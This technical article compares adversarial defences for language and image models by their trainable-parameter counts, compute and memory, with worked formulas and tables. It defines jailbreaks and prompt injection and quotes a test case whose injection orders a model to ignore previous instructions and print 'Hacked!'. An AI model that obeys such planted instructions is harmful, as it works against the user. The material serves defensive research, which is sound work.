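# Counting trainable parameters as a measure of what an adversarial defence costs

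## What is being counted, and why defence papers report it

An adversarial defence is a change to a machine-learning model, or to its input, intended to keep the model's behaviour correct when someone manipulates that input. Most defences are produced by training, in which an algorithm adjusts numbers inside or around the model until its outputs improve by some measure. Papers that propose a defence often report how many numbers the algorithm could adjust, called the number of trainable parameters. This number varies enormously. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) protects a language model with some 46,000 learned numbers, whereas retraining the whole model would involve 70 billion. Authors commonly present a low count as a sign that a defence needs few resources, but this may be true of some resources and not others.

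### The attacks, and how defenders keep score

Research on these attacks began in earnest with image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The usual illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to people. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the effect to the large number of pixels in an image. Changes too small to see can each push the network's output slightly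 in the same direction, and together they shift it a lot.

Language models brought two further attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its designers meant to prevent, such as giving out harmful knowledge. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping that the model will carry them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a typical test case for prompt injection in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*. The user asks the model to correct the grammar of a paragraph that ends with an order to ignore previous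 instructions and print "Hacked!".

Defenders score such tests by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low ASR is not enough on its own, because a model that refused every request would score zero. So papers also report utility, which is how well the defended model still does ordinary tasks such as answering exam questions, following instructions and calling the right tools.

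A defence's measured robustness also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after every detail of the defence is fixed, and with knowledge of those details. Nasr and colleagues found that testing with a fixed list of older attacks makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

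### Adversarial training

The best-known general recipe for a defence is adversarial training, that is, training on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on a network that recognises handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean images and to altered ones. The network's error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the recipe its standard mathematical form, which for a training set of n examples reads:

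$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker alters xᵢ by δᵢ, which must come from a set S of permitted alterations. For images, these are usually the alterations that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

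The inner maximum in the formula represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted alteration that makes the current model's answer as wrong as possible. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters that keep the damage from this worst case small, on average over the data. In practice, training alternates between the two. The training program takes a batch of inputs and moves each one several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back into the permitted set whenever it leaves it. The program then trains the model on the altered inputs as if they were ordinary data.

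The parameter count covers only θ in this formula. The alterations δ are also found by optimisation, repeated for every input, but they are discarded and not counted, however much computation they took to find. The formula also does not require θ to contain every weight of the model. A defender may fix almost all of the weights and minimise over the rest, or over a few new parameters added for the purpose.

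Defences against prompt injection often keep the minimisation over the model's parameters but replace the maximisation, a search for the worst possible injection, with something simpler. Chen and colleagues, for instance, leave half of their training examples unchanged and add injected instructions of two prepared kinds to the rest. The model learns to answer the user's request in either case. Removing the search does not change the question of which parameters training may change.

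### Trainable parts and frozen parts

Nearly all of this training uses gradients. The program runs the model on some examples and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the model to find each trainable number's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. An optimiser nudges every trainable number in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. Common optimisers such as Adam also store a few extra values for each trainable number, including a running average of its recent gradients, and these values are called the optimiser state.

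The number of trainable parameters is the number of individual scalars that training may change. It excludes frozen weights, which help produce the model's output but which the optimiser never changes and stores nothing for. It also excludes the training examples, the number of steps, and settings chosen by hand, such as the learning rate. The count does not measure how much training changes each scalar.

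Four kinds of trainable part recur in the defence literature. The simplest is the whole model. Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and may change all of them, producing a new model of the same size.

A LoRA adapter is much smaller. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular matrices. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze such a matrix and train two thin matrices beside it, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide. Their product is a correction of the same shape as the original matrix, though it cannot represent every possible change to that matrix. One of the two starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. After training, an engineer can add the correction to the original matrix, and the adapted model then runs as fast as before.

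Soft tokens change a model's input without changing its weights. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A soft token is an extra vector in that sequence whose values come from training rather than from a word. Chen and colleagues place five of them in front of the model's input. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) does much the same for image models, adding ten learned vectors to the sequence of image patches that the model processes.

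Small internal corrections change the model's computation partway through. Shilov and colleagues work on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. They sort tokens into trusted text (the user's request), untrusted text (such as a web page fetched by a tool) and formatting marks, and they give every head a small table of attention gates. Each gate is a learned number that scales how much the head reads from one of these classes, from almost nothing to the normal amount. The head then rescales its attention to sum to one, so attention withdrawn from untrusted text shifts to the rest of the text. If all the tokens belong to one class, the gates cancel out and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

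*ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, a more general correction of this type. As a model processes text, it holds a vector for every token at every layer. ReFT adds a learned adjustment to these vectors at a few chosen layers, for a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. The adjustment can move each vector only along a small number of directions. The rationale is that interpretability research had found a good deal of meaning encoded in such directions, so editing the vectors might be more effective than editing weights.

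### From ordinary tasks to defences

Soft tokens, LoRA and ReFT all began as ways of adapting large models to ordinary tasks. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) wanted one frozen model to serve many language tasks, with a short learned prompt for each task instead of a separate copy of the model. They already described the saving as a reduction of "over five orders of magnitude". Hu and colleagues addressed the same problem for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so few organisations could afford to keep a fine-tuned copy for each task.

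Defence researchers adopted these tools within a few years. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran adversarial training on models that handle images and text together, but updated only the LoRA matrices. Chen and colleagues describe their defence as prompt tuning. Adoption has been partial, though. Fu and Zhang's survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), lists what each method optimises. Of the ten methods that act at training time, eight update one or both of the model's encoders or the whole model, and the other two learn only a text prompt.

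It was not obvious that the tools would carry over to adversarial training, but Ji and colleagues report that low-rank changes to a model's weights suffice there too. Hu and colleagues had conjectured that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple, low-rank change, but their evidence came from tasks without an attacker. Mądry and colleagues had found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Their finding concerns the size of the whole network, however, and a small trainable part attached to a very large frozen model may have enough capacity.

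In ordinary prompt tuning the task is the same for every example, but a defensive token has to work with any instruction a user might give while suppressing instructions from elsewhere. Lester and colleagues got their best results by starting the soft tokens from the vectors of real words. Chen and colleagues did better with random starting values, and suspect that the harder objective is the reason.

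### Five claims resting on one number

The habit of reporting the parameter count came to defence papers with the tools, as did at least five arguments about what a low count is good for. The papers seldom distinguish between these arguments.

A low count saves optimiser memory because frozen weights need no optimiser state. Hu and colleagues report that this cuts the memory needed to train a large model by up to two thirds. A low count also saves storage, because only the trained numbers need a new file. They calculate that a hundred LoRA versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it the one shared original, while a hundred full copies take up 35 terabytes. Both savings follow more or less directly from the count, since every trainable number takes up a certain number of bytes.

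Parameter count is less closely tied to ease of release. Chen and colleagues envisage a company publishing defensive tokens alongside its model, so that developers can put them in front of the input where security matters and leave them out where it does not. Without the tokens, the model runs exactly as before. This convenience comes at least as much from where the trained parameters sit as from how few there are. They concede that a developer could also switch on a LoRA adapter only when needed, but object that the provider would have to change its serving infrastructure. That objection has little to do with the adapter's size.

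Another claim is that a defence with few parameters changes the original model only a little, and so does less harm to its utility. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why their tokens reduce ordinary performance so little. Shilov and colleagues make the related argument that a restricted trainable part has less capacity to learn accidental patterns from narrow training data. Either may well be right, but a defence that adds few parameters, such as five tokens, can still add very large values. Chen and colleagues measured their tokens on one model by adding up the absolute values of each vector's entries. The average was 4,332, compared with 34 for an ordinary word's vector.

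For many readers, the most important claim is that a defence with few trainable parameters takes little computation to train. Ji and colleagues motivate their method by noting that adversarial training takes a lot of computation when every weight may change, and Pulfer and colleagues attribute their tokens' fast convergence to the small number of parameters. But Chen and colleagues, who train a similar number of parameters, state that optimising them takes about as much computation as fine-tuning the model would.

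A defence can take little storage but a lot of compute to train, or be easy to release but still disrupt the model's behaviour. Memory and storage needs can mostly be calculated. Training compute and the effect on the model have to be measured, and separately, because neither can be inferred from the other.

The parameter count is popular partly because it is the same on any hardware. Training time depends on the chips, the software and the batch size, and memory use depends on the numerical precision and on how engineers divide the model among machines. Readers can usually work out the count from a paper's description of the method, given the model's dimensions and a few settings, without running code or relying on reported timings. It also makes for a striking graph, and both *ReFT* and Ji and colleagues plot performance against it. Rough values are good enough because the figures run from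 tens of thousands to tens of billions. Whether an adapter has 30 million parameters or 60 million makes no difference to a comparison with a defence that has 20,000.

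## How the counts are computed and compared by powers of ten

Almost every count in this literature can be computed from a few dimensions of the model (the length of its internal vectors, its number of layers, its number of attention heads) and one size that the defender picks, such as a rank or a number of tokens. The counts are worth recomputing because authors round and convert them differently, and the order of two defences can reverse when the unit changes.

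### A formula for each kind of trainable part

For n soft tokens in a model whose vectors have d entries, the count is

$$N_{\text{tokens}} = n\,d$$

Chen and colleagues train five soft tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8.03 billion parameters, each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which makes 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable parameters, rounded in the paper to 20,000. Five tokens come to 17,920 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B and 15,360 in Falcon3-7B, which they also defend, because those models use shorter vectors. The number of layers does not affect the count, since soft tokens enter only at the input.

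Attention gates depend on depth and on the number of heads, but not on the length of the vectors. Shilov and colleagues use C = 3 classes of text, and a gate applies to each pairing of a class that reads with a class that it reads from. Every head therefore has a 3 × 3 table. With h heads in each of L layers, the count is

$$N_{\text{gates}} = L\,C^2\,h$$

Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, has 80 layers of 64 heads, so it has 80 × 9 × 64 = 46,080 gates. A fourth class of text would raise this to 81,920. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, heads can also assign attention to a "sink", a slot whose share the model then discards. The sink has its own gate for each reading class, so the table grows to 3 × 4, and 24 layers of 64 heads give 24 × 12 × 64 = 18,432 gates.

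For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter of rank r have r × d_in and d_out × r entries. Summing over all the matrices that the defender chooses to adapt gives

$$N_{\text{LoRA}} = \sum r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

As a baseline for their tokens, Chen and colleagues train an adapter of rank 64 on the query and value projections. The query projection helps determine which other tokens each token draws information from, and the value projection computes the information it passes on. They report the adapter's size only as 0.34% of the weights, but the count can be calculated from the formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query projection has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its adapter has 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 parameters. The value projection has only 1,024 outputs, because several heads share each value vector, so its adapter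 has 64 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 327,680. The total over 32 layers is 27,262,976, which matches the reported 0.34% of the model's 8.03 billion weights.

That percentage compares the size of the adapter with the size of the model. The adapter changes a much larger share of the weights, because it changes every entry of the query and value projections, which hold about 671 million weights, or 8.4% of the model.

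An adapter's parameter count depends on its rank and on the number and size of the matrices it covers. Shilov and colleagues compare their gates with SecAlign, an earlier defence against prompt injection that trains a LoRA adapter. The published SecAlign adapter for Llama-3.3-70B has rank 32 and covers five matrices in each layer, including the three large ones in the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). The formula gives 4,358,144 parameters per layer and 348.7 million over 80 layers, which matches the 349 million that Shilov and colleagues report. The feed-forward matrices account for 81% of the total. For GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues trained their own SecAlign adapter, with rank 64 on the query and value projections and rank 2 on the feed-forward blocks. Each layer of this model has 32 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and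 each expert has its own pair of thin matrices, so the rank-2 part accounts for 22.1 million of the adapter's 38 million parameters.

Representation fine-tuning corrects an internal vector **h** at a chosen layer:

$$\Phi(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} + R^{\top}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b} - R\mathbf{h})$$

The r rows of R pick out the directions along which the correction may move the vector. W and **b** determine where along those directions it should end up. Since R and W each have r × d entries and **b** has r, the count for one layer is

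$$N_{\text{ReFT}} = r\,(2d + 1)$$

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use such a correction in LAT-ReFT, a defence for language models that classify text, for instance as spam. With rank 64 at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives 524,352 trainable parameters. The same correction is applied to every token in a window near the end of the input, so widening the window does not change the count. Learning a separate correction for each position would multiply the count by the length of the window.

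In sparse fine-tuning, the defender marks certain existing weights as trainable, and the count is the number of weights marked. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) use a method called SAFT to mark 3.1 million of the 85.2 million weights in ViT-B, an image classifier.

The table below puts these counts together. The last column shows how many times more numbers full fine-tuning of the same model would train.

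| Model | Trainable part | Count | log₁₀ of count | Share of model | Full fine-tuning ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 soft tokens (Chen and colleagues) | 20,480 | 4.31 | 0.00026% | 390,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReFT, rank 64, one layer (He and colleagues) | 524,352 | 5.72 | 0.0065% | 15,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, rank 64, two matrices per layer (Chen and colleagues) | 27,262,976 | 7.44 | 0.34% | 295 |
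| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 8.03 billion | 9.90 | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Attention gates (Shilov and colleagues) | 18,432 | 4.27 | 0.00009% | 1.1 million |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SecAlign's LoRA adapter | 38 million | 7.58 | 0.18% | 550 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | All weights | 21 billion | 10.32 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Attention gates (Shilov and colleagues) | 46,080 | 4.66 | 0.00007% | 1.5 million |
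| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign's LoRA adapter | 349 million | 8.54 | 0.50% | 200 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | All weights | 70 billion | 10.85 | 100% | 1 |
| ViT-B | Selected weights (Wang and colleagues) | 3.1 million | 6.49 | 3.6% | 27 |
| ViT-B | All weights | 85.2 million | 7.93 | 100% | 1 |

Labels such as "full fine-tuning" and "parameter-efficient" are relative to a model's size. Full fine-tuning of ViT-B trains about a quarter as many parameters as the SecAlign adapter for Llama-3.3-70B. The count can vary even for a single defence. Shilov and colleagues also test ASIDE, which marks untrusted text by rotating its token vectors. They trained it on GPT-OSS-20B both by full fine-tuning, which trains 21 billion parameters, and with LoRA adapters, which train tens of millions.

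### Rounding to a power of ten

Two counts N₁ and N₂ differ by log₁₀(N₁/N₂) orders of magnitude, which is the difference between their entries in the logarithm column. On Llama-3.3-70B, the SecAlign adapter has about 7,600 times as many trainable parameters as the gates, a difference of 3.9 orders of magnitude. Full fine-tuning trains 1.5 million times as many parameters as the gates have, a difference of 6.2 orders.

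Rounding each count to a power of ten before comparing them makes the comparison unreliable. Rounding down puts both the 20,480 numbers in five soft tokens and the 46,080 gates at 10⁴. Rounding to the nearest power on a logarithmic scale puts the boundary at 10^4.5, or about 31,600, so the tokens stay at 10⁴ and the gates move up to 10⁵. One author could therefore call the two defences equal in size and another could put them an order of magnitude apart, although one count is 2.25 times the other. Rounding down can also hide a larger gap, since 11,000 and 95,000 both become 10⁴.

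The remedy is to take the ratio of the two counts first and round afterwards. This matters for comparisons among the very small defences, where the choice of rounding rule can create or erase the whole difference. It hardly affects the comparisons that defence papers emphasise, because gates and LoRA adapters remain three or four orders of magnitude apart under any rounding rule.

### What a percentage does to the comparison

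The soft-token defence trains fewer parameters than the gate defence, but a share of its model almost four times as large. Five soft tokens are 0.00026% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the gates are 0.00007% of a 70-billion-parameter one.

The two defences were applied to different models, so neither ordering is much use for comparing the methods themselves. Applying both formulas to the same model gives a fairer comparison. On Llama-3.3-70B, which uses vectors of 8,192 entries, five soft tokens would have 40,960 parameters, slightly fewer than the gates. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the gates would have 9,216 parameters, less than half as many as the soft tokens. Which defence is smaller therefore depends on the model, and on either model the two counts differ by at most about a third of an order of magnitude.

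The percentage of parameters trained also falls as models grow, even when the defence is unchanged. A model's total number of weights grows roughly in proportion to L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is their width. A LoRA adapter of fixed rank grows only with L × d, and a fixed number of soft tokens only with d. Moving the same defence to a larger model can therefore lower the percentage while increasing the number of parameters trained.

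LAT-ReFT trains a small percentage of a model's parameters, but that can still be a large number. He and colleagues list it at 0.0066% of Llama-3.1-8B, which is about half a million parameters, or 25 times as many as in five soft tokens. For Pythia-1.4B, a much smaller model, the percentage is three times as high, at 0.0203%, but the count is half as large, at around 262,000, because Pythia's vectors are half as long. The abstract's figure of 0.0118% is an average of the percentages for three models, so it can't be converted into a count.

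Percentages also depend on the denominator, which is not always the same. When He and colleagues estimate computing work, they take Llama-3.1-8B to have 7.50 billion parameters, presumably because a classifier doesn't need the final layer that scores every word in the vocabulary. The 524,352 numbers are 0.0070% of 7.50 billion and 0.0065% of the full 8.03 billion. The published 0.0066% matches neither, but it can be reproduced by adding the 8,192 weights of a two-class output layer and dividing by the full size. Their LoRA baseline seems to use the smaller denominator. They report it as 0.5559% at rank 16, which fits an adapter on all seven matrices of every layer (41.9 million numbers, more than Chen and colleagues train at rank 64) only if the model has about 7.5 billion parameters. The discrepancy is a few per cent and changes no conclusion, but the percentages are not reliable to all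 four decimal places.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the share also depends on whether the denominator includes all parameters or only those used on each token. GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion parameters but uses only about 3.6 billion on any one token, so the gates' share is nearly six times as large when measured against the parameters in use.

### How recent papers report their counts

Papers often use one form for their own defence and another for its rivals.

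| Source | Form for its own defence | Form for rival defences | Still needed to get a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Exact count (46,080; 18,432) | Rounded millions and billions | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of tokens, and "~20k" once | Percentage (0.34%) | Vector length; matrix sizes for LoRA |
| He and colleagues | Percentage (0.0066%) | Percentage (0.5559%, 100%) | Vector length and rank, or the denominator |
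| Wang and colleagues | Millions and a percentage (3.1M, 3.6%) | Millions and a percentage (4.7M, 5.5%) | Nothing |

A reader comparing a row in one paper with a row in another usually has to go back to the formulas. Token counts are the hardest to compare across papers, since a token may consist of 3,072 numbers in one model and 8,192 in another. Exact parameter counts are the easiest to compare, and they suit very small defences, for which the exact figure is short enough to print.

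A paper's parameter count can differ from the percentage it states. Wang and colleagues describe their method throughout as training the top 5% of weights, chosen from the attention and feed-forward matrices, but their results list 3.1 million of ViT-B's 85.2 million parameters, or 3.6%. Restricting the choice to those matrices does not explain the gap, because they hold nearly all of the model's weights, and 5% of them would be about 4.2 million.

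An adapter's parameter count can also depend on how the software stores the model. An attention layer has separate query, key and value projections, but many programs keep all three in one large matrix. For ViT-B, LoRA at rank 32 on all attention and feed-forward matrices has 5.3 million trainable parameters if the three are separate and 4.7 million if they are joined. Wang and colleagues report 4.7 million for LoRA at that rank, but the match may be a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 2.4 million for the smaller ViT-S, where they report 1.1 million. An error of this size doesn't matter when counts are compared by powers of ten, but it does matter to a claim that 3.1 million is an improvement on 4.7 million.

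### Numbers that are counted but redundant

Some trainable numbers duplicate the work of others. A gated attention head divides its attention among tokens according to

$$a_j = \frac{\gamma_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \gamma_k\, e^{s_k}}$$

where s_j is the head's original score for token j and γ_j is the gate for that token's class. If training multiplied all the gates in a row of the table by the same factor, the factor would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Gates of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on trusted, formatting and untrusted text therefore do exactly the same as gates of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Shilov and colleagues point out the cancellation but keep all nine gates per head in their count. Only the ratios within each row of three matter, so each row has two independent numbers and each head has six. For Llama-3.3-70B that leaves 30,720 of the 46,080. On GPT-OSS-20B, where the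 sink adds a fourth entry to each row, 9 of every 12 gates are independent, or 13,824 in all.

This correction happens to cross the rounding boundary. The 70-billion-parameter model has just under 31,600 independent gates, which rounds to 10⁴ by either rule, so the apparent order-of-magnitude difference between the gates and five soft tokens disappears.

LoRA has a similar redundancy. If B is the tall matrix and A the wide one, then for any invertible r × r matrix G

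$$BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A)$$

The two sides make the same correction to the model with different trained numbers, which removes r² degrees of freedom from each adapted matrix. At rank 64 that is 4,096 per matrix and 262,144 across Chen and colleagues' adapter, just under 1% of the total. ReFT also loses r², partly because the rows of R must be perpendicular and have length one, and partly because rotating R, W and **b** together doesn't change the result. For LAT-ReFT on Llama-3.1-8B, the loss is again 4,096 numbers, less than 1% of the total.

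Whether to subtract redundant parameters depends on the purpose of the count. The optimiser stores and updates all 46,080 gates, so the full count is right for estimating memory use. The count of independent parameters is right for arguing that a defence has little capacity to learn accidental patterns. It is a third lower than the full count for the gates but practically the same for LoRA and ReFT.

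### Numbers that never enter the count

Each parameter counts once, whatever its precision. GPT-OSS-20B is released with most of its weights in about 4 bits each, whereas Shilov et al. train their gates in a 16-bit format. When they fine-tune the whole model for ASIDE, they keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. He et al. add their LoRA baseline to a model compressed to 4 bits. If its parameters are stored in 16 bits, an adapter with 0.56% as many parameters as such a model takes up about 2.2% as many bytes.

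Discrete prompts have no trainable numbers in the usual sense. Chen and colleagues include a baseline built with TextGrad, a program that uses a language model's feedback to rewrite a readable prompt. Its trainable-parameter count is zero, although it used eight examples in each of 150 steps, or 1,200 in total, to choose the words. The zero is partly informative, because a readable prompt offers far fewer possibilities than a soft one. Picking one token from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, whereas a soft token of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536. Chen and colleagues credit their tokens' advantage over written prompts to this larger space. But the zero leaves out the search, which took computation and fitted the defence to data, as training would have.

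Other defences score weights that they then freeze. Before SAFT trains its 3.1 million weights, Wang and colleagues make one pass over the training set to find which weights receive the largest gradients under attack. The method depends on scoring practically every weight in the model, but the count excludes the frozen ones. This is consistent with the definition, because frozen weights keep their original values in the finished defence. The count also excludes the record of which weights were selected. Unlike a soft token or a gate, which has a fixed place in the model, scattered weights need their positions stored, and a file that lists a 32-bit position beside every 32-bit value is twice as large as the count suggests.

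The parameter count excludes a first stage of training, in which He and colleagues attach an output layer to a pretrained language model and fine-tune all of its weights for three epochs on up to 20,000 ordinary examples. They then freeze the result and add the correction whose size they report. Leaving out the first stage is reasonable here, because the classifier would need it even if nobody attacked it, and their full-parameter baseline also starts from a fine-tuned classifier. Leaving it out would be misleading if it contributed to robustness.

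The count also leaves out auxiliary models, which is a larger omission. He and colleagues generate attacks on a copy of the classifier with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed. To train GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, a model about six times the size, write the reasoning that accompanies the training answers. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses two auxiliary models to train a model against prompt injection. One proposes injections and the other scores the defended model's responses, with up to 240 attempts per training example. The weights of both auxiliary models stay fixed, so no convention would add them to the count. Chen, Peng and colleagues have also released the injections this search produced, so another developer can now train the same number of parameters with far less computation.

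### Hyperparameters, and a defence with three of them

The count leaves out hyperparameters, the settings chosen by hand. There are few of them, but each value tried may require a complete training run. On GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues trained their gates at four learning rates and their SecAlign adapter at five. For the correction, He and colleagues use the eighth layer in Llama-3.1-8B and the eighteenth in Qwen-2.5-3B, and they also swept over layers and attack strengths for their full-parameter baseline.

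A defence can consist entirely of hyperparameters. Shilov and colleagues tried replacing their learned gates with a single hand-set value that reduces attention to untrusted text equally in every head. This version has one hyperparameter and no trainable parameters, and it balanced security and utility less well than the learned gates.

An older defence for image classifiers, described in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018), replaces a few pixels in each image with randomly chosen neighbours and then smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which suppresses fine noise. It leaves the classifier unchanged. Prakash and colleagues argued that it was preferable to defences that retrain the classifier because it had only three hyperparameters, far fewer than the number of parameters in the networks it protected. These were the number of pixels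 to replace, the size of the neighbourhood and the strength of the smoothing. The team searched for the best values on 300 images kept apart from the test set, and chose 100 pixels, a window of 10 and a strength of 0.04.

The argument is partly right, since a search over three settings takes little compute and three settings cannot memorise 300 images. But it compares hyperparameters with learned weights. By the definition used for the other defences in this literature, Pixel Deflection has zero trainable parameters, as does any fixed filter, whether or not it works. The figure of three also leaves out a good deal. The defence replaces background pixels more often than pixels of the main object, which it locates with an activation map showing the regions a trained network relies on to recognise a class. Prakash and colleagues took a weighted average of the maps for the five most likely classes.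 The choice of five is another setting, and the network behind the maps has millions of learned weights. They also chose the smoothing rule after comparing four alternatives, and the type of noise filter after comparing five.

Within months, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% using existing attack methods and changing each pixel by at most 4/255. They reported this in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*.

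## Measurements of computing work and memory

A frozen model still processes every example with all of its weights, however few parameters training changes. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of the computation and memory a defence saves by training fewer parameters, and researchers have timed enough training runs to check that estimate.

### Computing work per token

The usual hardware-independent measure of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. When a model with N weights processes a token, almost every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs.

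At each layer, the backward pass computes how the loss depends on the layer's input and how it depends on the layer's weights. The layer below uses the first result to continue the calculation. Each computation takes about 2N FLOPs over the whole model, as does the forward pass, so full fine-tuning takes about 6N FLOPs per token.

Freezing the weights removes only the calculation of their own gradients. The program still has to work back through the frozen layers to reach a trainable part near the input. With P trainable numbers and everything else frozen, the work per token is

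$$W_{\text{full}} \approx 6N, \qquad W_{\text{frozen}} \approx 4N + 2P$$

Freezing nearly all of a model therefore saves at most a third of the work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, derives the same ratio for LoRA, with slightly more than two thirds of the work remaining. An adapter's share of the work is 6P rather than the formula's 2P, because its thin matrices are added to the model and need their own forward and backward passes.

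On Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning takes about 48.2 billion FLOPs per token. The rank-64 LoRA adapter that Chen and colleagues train as a baseline takes about 32.3 billion, and their five soft tokens take about 32.1 billion. Cutting the trainable parameters from 8.03 billion to 27 million saves a third of the computation, but cutting them by a further factor of 1,300 saves only another half a per cent. The soft tokens also add five positions to every input, so by these figures they take more computation than the adapter on inputs shorter than about 980 tokens.

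Chen and colleagues explain that their method, like fine-tuning defences, sends gradients back through the whole model. One pass over about 51,000 training examples took an hour on four A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They did not try to reduce these computing requirements, reasoning that companies that provide models are generally wealthy.

In practice the saving is often less than a third. Part of a language model's work is comparing tokens with one another, which involves no weights, so freezing weights doesn't reduce it. Thinking Machines leaves this work out of its calculation and notes that it could be significant for long inputs. Many programs also use activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds about 2N FLOPs whether or not the weights are frozen, so the total becomes 8N without freezing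 and 6N with it, and the saving falls to a quarter. Shilov and colleagues use activation checkpointing to train both their gates and their SecAlign adapter.

### The depth of the earliest trainable part

The backward pass can stop as soon as it has reached the earliest trainable part. If a fraction ρ of the layers lies between that part and the output, the work per token is

$$W \approx 2N(1+\rho) + 2P$$

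ρ is 1 for soft tokens, because they enter at the input, and close to 1 for attention gates and for LoRA adapters that cover every layer. For the single correction that He and colleagues train at the eighth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ρ is about 0.72, which gives about 3.4N.

The depth of the trained parameters in the network can easily affect compute more than their number. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 218 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many parameters as five soft tokens. But training that layer alone would take about 18 billion FLOPs per token, a little over half as many as training the soft tokens, because the backward pass would stop at that layer.

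In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) separates the effect of depth from that of trainable parameter count. Ko fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, by training selected columns of its weight matrices. Training columns in every layer took 6 hours and 4 minutes. Training twice as many columns per layer in only the upper half of the model kept the count the same but took 4 hours and 19 minutes, 29% less. The formula gives a 25% reduction. A third run, on the upper three quarters of the layers, took 13% less time than training every layer, although its count was about an eighth higher.

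On MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, the model scored only 47.1% after the shortest run, which trained the upper half of the layers. It scored 52.0% after training in either every layer or the upper three quarters, and 45.9% before any training. Another reason for a defence to start early is that He and colleagues found that a correction placed late in the model let far more attacks through. They suggest that by that late point the attacker's alteration has already spread through many layers.

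### Memory

Memory depends more directly than computing work on the number of trainable parameters. In a common setup, the Adam optimiser with mixed numerical precision, each trainable weight takes 16 bytes. Two hold the working copy, two hold the gradient, four hold a more precise copy that the optimiser updates, and eight hold Adam's two running averages. A frozen weight needs only its two-byte working copy.

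| What trains on Llama-3.1-8B | Trainable parameters | FLOPs per token | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 8.03 billion | 48.2 billion | 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 64, two matrices per layer | 27.3 million | 32.3 billion | 16.5 GB |
| Five soft tokens | 20,480 | 32.1 billion | 16.1 GB |

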